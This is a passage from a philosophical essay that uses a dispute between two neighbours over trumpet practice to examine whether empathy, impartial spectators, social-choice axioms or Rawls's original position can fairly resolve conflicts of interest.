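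The difference can change the verdict. Suppose the scores in the table, *s*, measure how well off each neighbour is, and the observer has an equal chance of being either one. More cautious observers will convert those scores into utilities differently from less cautious ones.

| Utility of a score *s* | Full evening | Short session | No playing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 11 | 10 | 8 | Full evening |
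| √*s* | 4.16 | 4.38 | 4 | Short session |
| −1/*s*² | −1.01 | −0.132 | −0.125 | No playing |

The numbers are sums of the two utilities. All three observers follow expected utility theory and treat the neighbours impartially, yet they make the same three choices as the advisers who added, multiplied and protected the worse off. An observer whose utility is the logarithm of the score always agrees with the adviser who multiplied. So the equal chance leads to the largest total of well-being only if the observer is neutral about risk. A cautious observer gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off.

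According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen thought that one of Harsanyi's theorems was "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense" and the other "primarily a representation theorem". The second phrase means, roughly, that moral value can be written as a sum, whatever is being added. Fleurbaey and Mongin add that economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept this criticism without examining it further. Weymark (2005) says in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that he and Sen had relied on the claim that the utilities in Harsanyi's theory only rank prospects, whereas adding utilities across people requires numbers whose differences are also meaningful.

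Harsanyi had replied to a related objection, that these utilities merely show who likes gambling. Suppose a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. Harsanyi infers that winning $1,000 matters to the man at least a thousand times as much as losing $5, perhaps because he needs the deposit for a car. Similarly, someone who risks their life to escape a government that bars them from university must want an education very badly.

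These inferences are sensible, but they work better when someone takes a risk than when someone refuses one. A timid man might need the car just as much and never buy a ticket. If the adviser judged need by willingness to take risks, the timid man's need would count for less.

A different defence, from John Broome and Hilary Greaves, is that well-being may have no exact quantity until somebody decides how to measure it. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* compares this to saying that one box is twice the size of another, which could mean twice the height or twice the volume. Choices between gambles offer a natural way to settle what "twice as well off" means, and if we adopt it, there is no longer a gap between utility and well-being.

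This defence makes Harsanyi's claim coherent. But people had to choose the measure, and an adviser who uses it has accepted that trade-offs between Ann and Ben should follow the gambles that one person would take alone. Rawls challenged much the same assumption when he objected that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasise a different difficulty, which is that neither of Harsanyi's theorems extends well to the framework most economists prefer, in which people use their own probabilities instead of given ones.

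Rawls doubted whether the observer's expectation makes sense. When Ann considers a gamble, she judges every outcome by her own aims, which unifies her calculation. Harsanyi's observer judges half the gamble by Ann's aims and half by Ben's, and has no aims of their own for comparing the two halves. Rawls also saw no reason for someone who knew nothing about their position to assume an equal chance of being in each one. He used a similar imagined choice to argue for quite different principles.

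The equal chance is easier to defend, because Harsanyi can say that it expresses impartiality and isn't meant as an estimate. The problem of unity is harder. His answer would be his "extended utility function", a formula that gives anyone's utility from the resources available to them and the psychological traits that shape their tastes. The formula is the same for everybody, so it puts Ann's evening and Ben's on one scale. Harsanyi admits that people have only rough personal estimates of it. Even an observer who knew it exactly would have to care only about how satisfied they ended up, whatever aims they had. But Ann might not want to exchange her love of music for tastes that are easier to satisfy, and it would be odd to call her irrational for that.

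### Levels and gains

Arrow came to the subject from the opposite direction, by asking what an adviser could do without comparing people at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes his question as which procedures there are for turning people's preferences into one ranking of the options. His theorem shows that no procedure satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking requirements. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, restate the problem for an adviser who has everyone's scores. They look for a rule that can rank at least three options consistently, whatever the scores are, and they use these requirements:

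- **Independence.** The ranking of two options depends only on people's scores for those two.
- **Pareto.** If one option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it ranks higher.
- **Anonymity.** If people swap scores, and nothing else changes, the ranking stays the same.

A small example shows why nobody can meet all three without comparing Ann and Ben. Suppose the adviser knows only how each neighbour ranks the options. Ann prefers the full evening to the short session, and Ben prefers the reverse. An adviser who ignores names has to call this a tie, since independence and Pareto together imply that the labels on the options don't matter either. Now add a short session with cake, which both neighbours prefer to the one without. Ann still likes the full evening most and Ben still likes it least, so the full evening must also tie with the short session with cake. If both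 short sessions tie with the full evening, they must tie with each other, even though both neighbours prefer the one with cake.

If the adviser gives up anonymity, only dictatorial rules are left, under which one neighbour gets their way whenever they have a strict preference, however much the other stands to lose.

Arrow himself discussed a way out, which he called extended sympathy: people can make judgements such as "it is worse to be Ben during a full evening of trumpet than to be Ann on a quiet one". *Extended Sympathy and the Possibility of Social Choice* (Arrow, 1978) explores what happens when an adviser can use such judgements. Arrow remained uneasy about them because comparing people in this way seemed to deny that there is something about each person that can't be compared. These judgements depend on perspective-taking and compare levels of welfare, so by themselves they show who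 is better off but not whether Ann's gain is larger than Ben's loss.

d'Aspremont and Gevers work out separately what follows from comparing gains and from comparing levels. Take an adviser who can compare only gains. This adviser can say that Ann gains 3 from a longer session and Ben loses 2, but not which of them is better off. Adding the same number to all of Ann's scores, or subtracting the same number from all of Ben's, therefore makes no difference.

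The adviser can compare the short session, (7, 3), with an imaginary evening that scores (9, 1). Subtracting 7 from both of Ann's scores and 1 from both of Ben's turns the short session into (0, 2) and the imaginary evening into (2, 0). These differ only in who gets the 2, so the adviser must call them a tie. The full evening, at (10, 1), is better for Ann than the imaginary one and no worse for Ben, so it beats the short session. The same reasoning works for any scores, so an adviser who meets the three requirements and compares only gains must choose the largest sum.

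An adviser who can compare only levels reaches a very different result. This adviser knows the order of the four levels in the full evening and the short session. From lowest to highest, they are Ben's in the full evening, Ben's in the short session, Ann's in the short session, and Ann's in the full evening. The adviser doesn't know how large the gaps are, so must give the same verdict whenever the levels come in that order.

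They can't call (10, 1) and (7, 3) a tie. If they did, (10, 1) would also tie with (7, 2), because the numbers fall in the same order. Then (7, 3) and (7, 2) would tie with each other, although (7, 3) is better for Ben and no worse for Ann. So either the worse-off neighbour wins every conflict of this kind, or the better-off neighbour does.

To extend the result to larger groups, d'Aspremont and Gevers require that people unaffected by the choice not influence it. They also add a minimal equity requirement, which rules out always giving priority to the best off. The only remaining rule is the one economists call leximin. An adviser who follows it chooses the option in which the worst-off person does best, and breaks ties by comparing the next worst off. For Ann and Ben, this means no playing.

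Peter Hammond had reached leximin in 1976 from a stronger assumption about equity. As Bosmans and Ooghe explain, he showed that leximin is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, Pareto and a further axiom, under which a transfer of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement however much welfare is lost in the process. If Ann's full evening scored 1,000 instead of 10, Ben's gain of 2 from the short session would still take priority over her loss of 993.

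Many people would accept something like this when the amounts are close and reject it when they are far apart. But Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, proved that under fairly general conditions, an adviser who applies this kind of equity whenever only two people are affected must also apply it when more people are affected. The worst-off person would then take priority over any number of people who were slightly better off. Harsanyi (1975) objected that this would lead to absurd decisions and discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone fortunate in some way, such as being in reasonably good health.

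The adviser with perfect empathy can compare both levels and gains, which is more information than either theorem allows, but the extra information makes the choice of rule less settled. The largest-sum rule and leximin both satisfy all the shared requirements when both comparisons are available, and d'Aspremont and Gevers left open which other rules do. To choose between these two, the adviser has to decide either that it doesn't matter who is better off, which singles out the sum, or that the size of Ann's loss doesn't matter as long as she stays better off than Ben, which singles out leximin.

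If Harsanyi is right about how people make the comparisons, empathy can supply them. The axioms are moral claims about which comparisons should count, and nobody can check them by imagining Ann's or Ben's evening more accurately. Ben's score of 1 already includes how bad the evening is for him, so giving him extra weight expresses a view about fairness. A defender of empathy might answer that anyone who really felt what it is like to be at 1 would give Ben priority, but an adviser who adds the scores can feel Ben's misery just as keenly.

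### Braithwaite's two musicians

Braithwaite hoped to find a fair division without asking how much people cared about each other. In his example, Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet. On any evening, both can play, neither can, or just one can. Each man likes best to play alone, but Matthew's worst outcome is silence, while Luke's is both playing at once. According to Rawls, Braithwaite's calculation gives Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

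In his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1958), Patrick Suppes outlines the method. Braithwaite first supposes that each of the two men tries to gain as much advantage over the other as he can, and finds where that contest would end. He then lets them cooperate, moving both to the best outcomes they can reach while keeping the same relative advantage. To compare their gains, he sets a common unit by assuming that each man benefits equally from a particular change of strategy while the other plays safe. Suppes admires the attempt but notes that Braithwaite defends this assumption almost entirely by geometry, which he doubts would do much to persuade the men to accept an arbitrator's advice.

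Matthew gets more evenings because he can threaten to play whatever Luke does, and Luke would suffer more from the result. Rawls objected that this division rewards threat advantage, which he didn't regard as a basis for fairness. He repeated the point in a later book, writing that a fair agreement must eliminate bargaining advantages that accumulate over time, and that "accidental influences from the past" should not affect it (quoted in Otsuka, 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*).

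The product rule can have the same fault. Ann and Ben's short session won partly because both would score 0 if they failed to agree. If Ann could play all evening without a deal, they would end up at (10, 1) when talks failed. She would have no reason to accept anything else, so the full evening would win. If the landlord would instead ban the trumpet when talks failed, they would end up at (4, 4), and Ben could insist on silence.

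Braithwaite's approach has some merit, because Matthew may reject an arrangement that gives him less than he could get by himself, and advice that one party ignores won't bring Luke much peace. This gives Luke reason to expect a bad bargain, but it doesn't make the bargain fair. Someone who felt for both men would probably favour Luke because he finds the noise harder to bear, whereas Braithwaite's calculation gives him fewer evenings for the same reason.

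### Taurek's coin

The philosopher John Taurek thought that in some conflicts we should give up looking for the better outcome. In an example from his 1977 paper *Should the Numbers Count?*, a man called David needs the whole supply of a drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each (as described in Lawlor 2006, *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*). An adviser who adds up the benefits will save the five. Taurek denied that their numbers alone were a reason to do so, because none of the five would lose more by dying than David would.

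He explained his attitude by his empathy for all six people. "I can empathize with each of them," he wrote, and he said he would not like to see any of them die. Since he couldn't save everyone, he asked why he shouldn't flip a coin and give each person an equal chance. He thought this would best express his equal concern and respect for them, though he can be read as saying only that he was inclined to flip the coin, not that everyone must.

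Flipping a coin suits this case better than Ann and Ben's, because half the drug won't save David and there is no equivalent of the short session. Many people still find this policy strange, and would save the five without caring any less about David. They can say that each of the five lives is as valuable as his, and that ignoring four of them is a poor way to show equal concern.

Even if we settle on a lottery, equal concern doesn't require a coin toss. Someone could instead write all six names on slips of paper and draw one. David would get the drug if his name were drawn, and it would save all five of the others if any of theirs were. Each person has the same chance of being drawn, just as each has the same chance of surviving the coin toss. But David's chance of living would be one in six with the slips and one in two with the coin.

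## Can sympathy correct itself by taking a wider view?

Taurek felt for all six people who needed the drug, but he still had to find some way to choose between them. Hume and Smith founded morality on sympathy, their word for empathy, but they thought it led to poor judgments unless people corrected it. To correct it, they proposed considering a dispute from a position that belongs to neither party. A person's response from that position is still a feeling. If this correction works, morality needs a higher-order process, but that process can itself consist of feeling.

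### Hume's common point of view

In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume compares people to strings wound to the same pitch, so that the movement of one passes to the rest. He says that an onlooker sees only the causes or effects of another person's feeling, infers the feeling from them, and forms such a lively idea of it that the idea becomes the feeling itself. Hume writes that seeing someone lay out the bandages and heat the irons before a terrible operation would be enough to fill him with pity and terror.

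Hume thinks people approve of a character trait mostly because they share the pleasure it tends to bring to the person who has it or to others. He himself raises the obvious objection that if esteem came from sympathy, it should fade with distance as sympathy does. People sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with compatriots than with foreigners, yet they esteem the same virtues equally in England and in China.

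He answers that people learn to allow for their position. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but nobody says that it has become less beautiful. Similarly, a man may feel more affection for his faithful servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, without ranking the servant's character higher. He knows that he would admire Brutus much more than the servant if both were equally close to him.

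Hume thinks people make this correction because they could not otherwise "converse together on any reasonable terms". Everyone sees things from a different position, and the positions keep changing, since a stranger may soon become a friend. If people judged only from their own positions, they would constantly contradict one another. They therefore adopt a common point of view, setting aside their own interests and sympathising with the person they are judging and those who deal with that person, because only those people's interests look the same to every onlooker.

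The correction often changes only what people say. A man may dislike a badly planned house on its owner's behalf and still refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. People say that reason requires them to be impartial, though they seldom manage it. By "reason" here, Hume means a calm, general feeling that comes from taking a distant view, so he thinks impartial people still judge by feeling.

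The common point of view would help the two biased advisers, the former brass player who favoured Ann and the night nurse who favoured Ben. Each could ask what someone without that history would feel. They could also excuse both neighbours, because Hume says that from this point of view we don't blame a man for opposing us when his own interest is at stake. But the original adviser has no bias to correct, and still sees that the trumpet will please Ann and distress Ben. Hume designed the common point of view for judging people's characters, and he treated single actions only as signs of character. An adviser who used it might conclude that Ann and Ben are both considerate people and still not know which should have the evening.

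### A fortune returned to a miser

Even someone who takes the common point of view may regret seeing justice done. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume describes a good man who restores a great fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot". The man acts justly, but the public suffers. Judges take money from the poor to give to the rich, and give the earnings of hard-working people to wasters. If we considered each case separately, Hume says, it would be as humane to decide against the law as to follow it.

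Hume concludes that people approve of the general scheme rather than each act within it. Stable property rules let everyone know what they can safely keep, and he thinks society would dissolve without them. Someone who sympathises with everyone who benefits will approve of the rules, and so of the man who follows them by returning the fortune.

Hume thinks people adopt the rules out of self-interest, not sympathy. They do so much as two men in a rowing boat pull together without having promised to, because neither gets anywhere unless the other rows too. Kindness could not have produced the rules, because people feel too little of it for strangers, and their kindness to relatives sets families against one another. People's untutored moral ideas don't help either, because they condemn anyone who puts a stranger before his own family. Hume says nature provides the remedy "in the judgment and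 understanding". Sympathy with the public interest comes later, and explains why people regard keeping the rules as a virtue and not merely as good sense.

Suppose Ann and Ben's building has a rule against music after nine. Ann has an audition tomorrow, and Ben has such a heavy cold that he can barely hear. Someone who felt for both of them would let her play until ten. Hume could still explain why she should stop at nine, since neighbours can't plan their evenings around a rule that lapses whenever someone feels sorry for another person. But a person who sympathised with everyone in the building could equally approve of a rule that began at eight, or one that set aside alternate evenings for music. Hume gives people a good reason to want a settled rule, but sympathy with the public interest may not be enough to determine which one.

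Hume also thought that if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, or if nature supplied everything in abundance, people would have no use for justice, because they would never have thought to separate one person's property from another's. He points out that friends and married couples already treat their possessions as common. Couples may share their money this way, but they can still disagree about whether to sleep with the window open. Affection makes each of them more willing to give way, but it doesn't settle which of them should, a problem Rawls noticed with perfect altruists.

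### Whose resentment can a bystander share?

Smith's version of sympathy is better suited to quarrels. Smith says a bystander feels what he imagines the sufferer *should* feel, after "bringing the case home to himself". The bystander's reaction can therefore differ from the sufferer's, and the difference provides a test. As Frazer describes it, the bystander imagines being the other person in that situation, compares his own reaction with the person's actual one, and approves to the extent that the two agree. If a man howls over a scratched finger, bystanders who imagine the scratch find they can't howl with him, and think he is making too much of it.

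This lets Smith distinguish between sharing people's suffering and sharing their resentment. Resentment is directed at the person who caused the harm, so a bystander has to consider that person's motives before joining in. If the bystander fully sympathizes with those motives, Smith says, he does not share the victim's resentment, however great the harm. When two people quarrel, a bystander who wholly adopts one side's resentment cannot share the other's. Smith thinks gratitude works the same way. If a man gives someone an estate merely because they have the same name, the motive is so silly that other people feel he deserves very little in return.

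Smith applies the point to a murderer on the scaffold. The crowd has some compassion for his misery, but if he were absurd enough to resent his judge, nobody would share his resentment. This answers Kant's convict well, who argued that the judge would not want to go to prison either. The judge can admit that he would hate prison and still pass sentence, because a bystander can share the victim's anger but not the convict's complaint. Frazer adds that a judge who let the man off would be failing to sympathise with the victim's justified resentment. That would explain why most people think punishment is required, which Slote's theory did not explain.

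Frazer also finds in Smith's lectures an answer to Baier's question about how anyone can tell by empathy what belongs to whom. If a man has picked an apple and somebody else wants it, an impartial spectator shares the picker's expectation of using it as he pleases, but can't sympathize with the other person's wish to take it. This is persuasive if the second person is merely greedy, but many spectators would easily sympathize with that wish if he were starving.

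When people judge a conflict they are involved in, their own interests look too large to them, as nearby objects do. Smith says that to compare those interests fairly with someone else's, they must first view both with "the eyes of a third person" who has no particular connection with either side.

Smith's best-known example is an earthquake that swallows up all of China. A humane European would express his sorrow at the news and then go about his business as usual. If he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, he would not sleep tonight. Yet he would be horrified to sacrifice a hundred million people to save the finger. Smith says that "reason, principle, conscience" restrain him, because benevolence, a "feeble spark", is too weak to do so. Through them he recognises that he is only one of the multitude and in no respect better than anyone else in it, and he acts from a love of what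 is honourable and noble in his own character.

Smith's impartial spectator allows people to feel more for some than for others. Smith says that a man who felt no more for the death of his own son than for that of another man's son would seem a bad father. Unlike the spectator in Rawls's account of utilitarianism, Smith's does not add up pleasures and pains. For Smith, a poor man must not steal from a rich one, even if he would gain far more than the rich man would lose. So Smith would not let the starving man take the apple just because he needed it more.

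### Ann and Ben before the spectator

Suppose that at seven in the evening, Ann has started to play and Ben is annoyed. Their adviser is equally fond of both and can take the position of Smith's third person.

The adviser first imagines being Ann, with years of practice behind her and a free evening at last, and finds that anyone in her position would want to play. She isn't playing to annoy Ben, and seven o'clock is not late, so the adviser can sympathize with her motives.

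Then the adviser imagines being Ben, home from a tiring day and hearing a trumpet through the wall. The adviser shares Ben's distress but can't share his resentment of Ann, having found nothing wrong with her motives. In terms Frazer takes from Smith, Ann has made Ben suffer but has not injured him, because only improper behaviour can cause an injury.

Now suppose instead that Ben asks Ann to stop, and she does but resents him for it. The adviser imagines how tired Ben is, can go along with his request, and so can't share Ann's resentment. Whichever of them gets their way, the other has no justified complaint. The adviser now knows that neither neighbour is to blame, but still doesn't know what should happen this evening.

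Smith's test works much better when somebody is behaving badly. If Ann plays at two in the morning, knowing that Ben gets up at five, few bystanders could sympathise with her, and most would share his anger. If Ben demands silence at noon on Saturdays because he enjoys being obeyed, they would side with Ann. Many real quarrels are like this, and an adviser who only compared how strongly the neighbours felt might misjudge them.

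The neighbours can also use the test on themselves. If they look at the evening as a stranger would, Ann may see that her music matters no more than Ben's rest and offer to stop at nine, and Ben may see that his irritation is out of proportion and accept. This is probably the most useful part of Smith's procedure. It works by making their desires compatible, but it may not fully succeed. If Ann offers to stop at nine and Ben holds out for eight, both may be behaving properly, and a bystander could sympathise with either.

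Smith says that nobody may hurt another person for their own benefit, even if the benefit is much greater than the hurt. This rule would favour Ben if it covered every hurt, even though Ann's desire to play is twice as strong as his desire for quiet. But Smith can hardly have meant every hurt, since a baker who sells better bread hurts the baker next door, and Smith goes on to condemn depriving someone of a thing *unjustly*. Whether Ann's trumpet playing wrongs Ben depends on what each neighbour can reasonably expect, as in the case of the apple. If their leases allow music until nine, the spectator will share Ann's expectation of playing until then. In that case, the spectator only endorses what a convention of the kind Hume described has already decided.

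### Regulated empathy

Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, restates Hume's and Smith's proposal in the language of modern psychology. Psychologists use "emotion regulation" for how people influence what they feel and how strongly. In Kauppinen's example, a beggar politely asks a rich man for a coin, the rich man brushes past him, and the beggar mutters "Jerk". Someone who empathises with the beggar will resent the rich man. But the rich man later explains that he has worked hard for his money and that pity discourages self-reliance, and someone who empathises with him may even resent the beggar.

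An onlooker who feels both resentments has to deal with them somehow, and the easiest way is to go on drinking with the rich man and forget about the beggar. That ends the onlooker's inner conflict but, as Kauppinen points out, it makes the conflict between people worse. He therefore recommends regulating empathy by reference to an ideal perspective. The onlooker considers how things look to each person concerned, then reconsiders what happened based on expectations that anybody could share, leaving out private loyalties and goals.

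Kauppinen prefers Smith to Hume on which feelings an onlooker should share. Hume's onlooker shares the pleasures and pains of the people around the person being judged. By that test, Kauppinen says, the Italian politician Silvio Berlusconi would be an excellent person, since his cronies no doubt liked having him around. Kauppinen's onlooker instead shares resentment and gratitude, which depend on people's motives as well as the effects of their actions. He thinks this can explain why many people refuse to sacrifice one person to save five. Someone who added up the suffering would favour the five. But people resent being used as a means to save others much more than they resent being left unsaved because a rescuer refused to use anyone that way.

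There is some evidence that people can regulate their feelings about a conflict. Kauppinen describes an experiment in which Eran Halperin and colleagues showed Israeli participants slides likely to make them angry with Palestinians. Participants who were asked to respond "like scientists, objectively and analytically" reported less anger than the others and more support for conciliatory policies. In a second experiment, about the Palestinian bid for United Nations membership, a similar effect lasted five months.

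These results are encouraging, but the experimenters asked participants for cold detachment, whereas Smith's spectator is supposed to feel for both sides. The participants may have become less angry without feeling any more sympathy for Palestinians. The experimenters also didn't ask them to judge either side morally. Kauppinen acknowledges these limits. Being calmer may well help people reach a fair settlement, but they could still accept an unfair one.

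Prinz thinks the whole approach is "bad psychology", because people rarely adopt a common point of view and can't feel for everyone in need. Kauppinen replies that people don't have to do this every time. Once they have formed a principle by empathising impartially with a few people, as in his example of the child and the cheats, they can apply it to cases with too many victims to imagine. Smith said much the same about how people arrive at general rules. This meets Prinz's objection by giving regulated empathy a smaller role. Regulated empathy explains where people's principles came from, but people make most everyday moral judgments by reasoning from those principles.

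### Where does the standard come from?

Anyone who corrects a feeling needs some idea of what counts as correct. Hume and Kauppinen mostly appeal to the practical need to agree. That need gives people a reason to look beyond their own points of view, but they could also agree on one that isn't impartial. For example, a village could end its quarrels by agreeing always to side with the older of two families. Hume could reply that the villagers would share the younger family's misery and so could never approve of the arrangement. That may be true of some villagers, but Kauppinen notes that people have regarded even slavery as morally permissible, and he suspects that the self-interest of the privileged explains why.

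Stueber (2015), in *Naturalism and the Normative Domain*, objects that if people listen to moral criticism only to get along with others, morality is "a glorified form of peer pressure". A footballer can ignore a critic who judges him by the rules of baseball, because he never agreed to play baseball. Moral critics, however, assume that the person they blame is already committed to the standard they apply. Stueber says that Hume never explains why anyone should be committed to the common point of view, and that Kauppinen hardly discusses the question.

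Stueber thinks Smith offers a better explanation than Hume. Hume's onlooker works out what someone is feeling and then catches the feeling. Smith's onlooker imagines the situation as the other person sees it, and so treats that person as someone with reasons for reacting as they do. But I can imagine someone's situation with their outlook or with my own, and the results can differ. If I imagine being a teenager in every respect, including the belief that my friends' opinion matters more than anything, I will find nothing to criticise in what the teenager does. If I keep my own outlook, I may find it silly. I then have to ask which outlook rests on more reasonable assumptions, and Stueber says I am already appealing to a neutral perspective when I ask that.

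He adds that people do this whenever others fail to understand them. Someone who hears "I just don't get you" feels less like a rational agent, and protests that the critic hasn't really considered their position. Suppose Ben tells Ann that she would understand if she lived on his side of the wall. He is asking her to see the evening from a point of view other than her own, and he can hardly refuse when she asks the same of him. This seems right about anyone who wants others to see their point, but it applies less to a neighbour who doesn't care whether anyone understands him and just bangs on the wall.

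If Stueber is right, the standard looks more like a demand of reason than a feeling. He calls the impartial spectator's perspective that of "practical reason", and leaves open whether sentiments alone can explain what makes a perspective impartial. Smith's earthquake example raises the same doubt. The man cares more about his finger than about a hundred million strangers. The thought that he is no better than they are corrects that feeling, so it can't simply be a report of it.

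Sympathy lets the adviser understand Ann's eagerness and judge whether Ben's anger is excessive, which a clerk who felt nothing could not do. To treat the two neighbours as equals, the adviser must also believe that neither matters more than the other. A follower of Hume would say that accepting this belief is itself a calm feeling. Perhaps it is, and the dispute may then be partly about the word "reason". But it still differs from sympathy, which is stronger for some people than for others until someone corrects it. The need to agree doesn't produce this belief either, since the villagers who always favour the older family agree with each other.

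### Does the spectator only approve of what is already right?

On Kauppinen's account, an impartial spectator shares the resentment of a person sacrificed to save five others. The five might also be resentful if nobody saved them, but the spectator does not share their resentment, or not as strongly. If the spectator reacts differently because using a person in that way is wrong and refusing to do so is not, then the spectator approves of what is right because it is right, and we must already know what is right to say how the spectator would react.

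Slote rejected Smith because of a version of this worry. According to Frazer, Slote argued that approval can help to explain what "right" means only if people can approve of something without first judging it right. In Smith's theory, approving of someone's behaviour is the same as judging it proper, so Slote considered the explanation circular. Frazer replies that Smith wanted to know how the mind arrives at moral judgements, not to define moral words, and that a psychologist can describe that process without defining "right". This is a fair defence of Smith as a psychologist, but it doesn't help an adviser who hopes to find out from the spectator what is right.

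A more ambitious reply is to describe the spectator without using moral words. Kauppinen comes close when he says that an impartial spectator is any normal person who favours nobody in particular and doesn't think themselves more important than others. Such a person can react without having a theory of right and wrong. Kauppinen cites the psychologist Martin Hoffman's story of a 17-month-old boy who saw a doctor give another child an injection, and hit the doctor. We can explain the boy's mistake without first deciding what is right, because he simply didn't know what injections are for. If he had known, and had been able to sympathize with the doctor's motives, he would presumably have stopped being angry. This correction isn't circular, since it requires only a fact and a second act of sympathy.

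Normal people can have bad reactions even when they know the facts. According to *Adam Smith and the Wealth-Worshipping Spectator*, Smith believed that people are naturally disposed to sympathise with the rich. In a commercial society, ambitious people imagine a spectator who admires wealth, and seek that spectator's approval instead of an impartial one's. If Ann were a wealthy soloist and Ben drove a bus, an adviser with this habit might find her wishes easier to share without suspecting that her wealth was the reason. We would like to disqualify such an adviser as a spectator. Smith writes of the resentment that "every reasonable man" would adopt, and Kauppinen of what a "normal, decent person" would feel. But if "reasonable" and "decent" are there to exclude snobs, we are again using moral words to describe the spectator.

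The best reply may be that people can correct their reactions a few at a time, without starting from a complete standard. Frazer points out that in Smith's theory people can disapprove of their own approval, so this correction can go on indefinitely. Kauppinen argues that people lose confidence in a moral belief when they learn that it comes from partiality or mere distance, but usually keep trusting one that comes from impartial empathy. An adviser who notices that she favours rich musicians can remember how it felt to be ignored for being poor, and correct for her bias. She uses some of her moral reactions to criticise other reactions, and she doesn't need to know beforehand whether Ann or Ben should win.

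Kidder (2021), in *The Role of Empathy in Moral Inquiry*, develops a similar idea while criticising Smith's spectator. Kidder sees impartiality as a method in which people should treat their moral views as fallible and test them by empathising with people unlike themselves, either by going through unfamiliar experiences or by talking to those who have. For example, the former brass player could spend a few nights in Ben's flat. She might then understand much better what he puts up with and be less confident in her advice.

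This kind of correction is circular only in the way that checking one witness against another is, and people learn a great deal from such checks. But witnesses who all grew up with the same prejudice may confirm one another's mistakes. Careful spectators may also continue to disagree. Stueber accepts that even impartial spectators might never reach a unanimous judgement, and thinks this may not be a bad thing, because their conversation can always continue. Suppose one spectator grew up in a house full of music and another in a house where the evenings were silent. After each has allowed for their upbringing as well as they can, one still thinks Ann should stop at nine, while the other thinks eight. Ann and Ben share a wall and need a decision tonight, even if the spectators could go on discussing it for years.

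## Must the answer be one that both parties could accept?

Ann and Ben could look for an arrangement that each of them could accept. Several philosophers think this is what makes an arrangement fair. For them, the higher-order process is a search for principles that people can justify to each person affected, rather than a way of adding up satisfactions or following a spectator's feelings. The idea comes from the social contract theories of Locke, Rousseau and Kant, and Rawls gave it its best-known modern form.

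### Choosing without knowing who you are

Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society's main institutions, such as its constitution and economy, if they had to agree on them permanently and nobody had a bargaining advantage. He calls this imaginary situation the original position. The people in it, whom he calls the parties, choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", which means they know general facts about psychology and economics but not their own class, talents, religion or aims in life.

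According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, one purpose of the veil is to remove threat advantage. Braithwaite's trumpeter got more evenings than the pianist because he could better stand the noise of both men playing at once. Behind the veil, neither man would know which instrument he played, so neither could use that noise as a threat.

People who don't know what they want have nothing to base a choice on, so Rawls gives each party one aim, to secure as many "primary goods" as possible. These are things useful for almost any plan of life: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social conditions for self-respect. The parties don't envy or care about one another. Rawls compares them to players who each want the highest score they can get, whatever the others score.

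Nobody in this position can arrange special advantages, and nobody has a reason to accept less than an equal share. The parties therefore begin with equal liberties, fair opportunities and an equal division of income and wealth. But some inequalities, such as higher pay for difficult work, could make everyone better off, and since the parties aren't envious, they have no reason to forbid these. The people who would gain least can still insist on equality, so anyone who gets a larger share has to be able to justify it to them.

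This reasoning leads to two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged and are attached to positions that everyone has a fair chance to reach. The first has priority, so a government may not restrict freedom of religion to raise wages.

Ann and Ben can borrow Rawls's method, though he didn't intend these principles for a quarrel over one evening. Suppose they have to choose a rule for all neighbours with thin walls, without knowing whether they will be musicians or light sleepers. Neither would propose that musicians or sleepers always get their way, because they might then lose out every evening. They would probably allow music for part of the evening. That is more guidance than the adviser got from feeling for both of them, though Ann and Ben could still disagree about whether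 the music should stop at eight or nine.

### Why the parties are not kind

Rawls bases justice on what imaginary parties who take no interest in one another would agree to. He expected some readers to accuse his theory of egoism, as Schopenhauer had accused Kant's ethics. He answers that they would be confusing the parties with real people who live by the principles. Real people know their position and could exploit it, so someone who keeps to fair terms anyway is not an egoist. The parties are behind a veil of ignorance and don't know who they will turn out to be, so each has to consider everybody's good. Rawls says that the veil and mutual disinterest together achieve "much the same purpose as benevolence".

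He had two reasons for not making the parties benevolent. If they knew everything about one another and also cared about one another, he would have to say how strong their benevolence was compared with their other desires, and he thought the situation would then be too complicated to yield a definite theory. He also thought benevolent parties would face the same problem he wanted to solve. In the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hard conflicts would be "simply reproduced within the sympathetic spectator's breast".

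Rawls makes one exception, for perfect altruists who want whatever a sympathetic spectator would approve of. They would choose the greatest total happiness, because a larger total would give them more happiness to sympathise with. They could settle Ann and Ben's quarrel, but only by treating the two neighbours' satisfactions as if they belonged to one person.

Rawls's example of the benevolent person who is about to split into all the members of society is meant to prevent this. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, she takes no chance on who she will be, and unlike Lewis's, she won't live through one life after another.

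The difference is clear from the earlier scores, which were 10 for Ann and 1 for Ben if she plays all evening, 7 and 3 for a short session, and 4 each for no playing. Someone who was going to live the evening twice might gladly accept 10 and then 1, but someone about to split knows that the person who becomes Ben will have only the 1. If she loves both future people as she loves herself, the larger total may not console her.

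Even so, as Rawls admitted, the example doesn't settle what she would choose. She might prefer the short session because Ann would lose so much from silence, or silence because it would be best for Ben.

Rawls nevertheless says that a love of mankind that respects the separateness of persons will use his two principles when the goods of different people conflict. This is more than the example supports, because many other principles also avoid merging people into one. He prefers his own because he thinks people would consent to them in a fair initial situation. A benevolent person who accepts that reason may make better decisions, but she has not derived the principles from her benevolence.

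### Okin's pregnant judges

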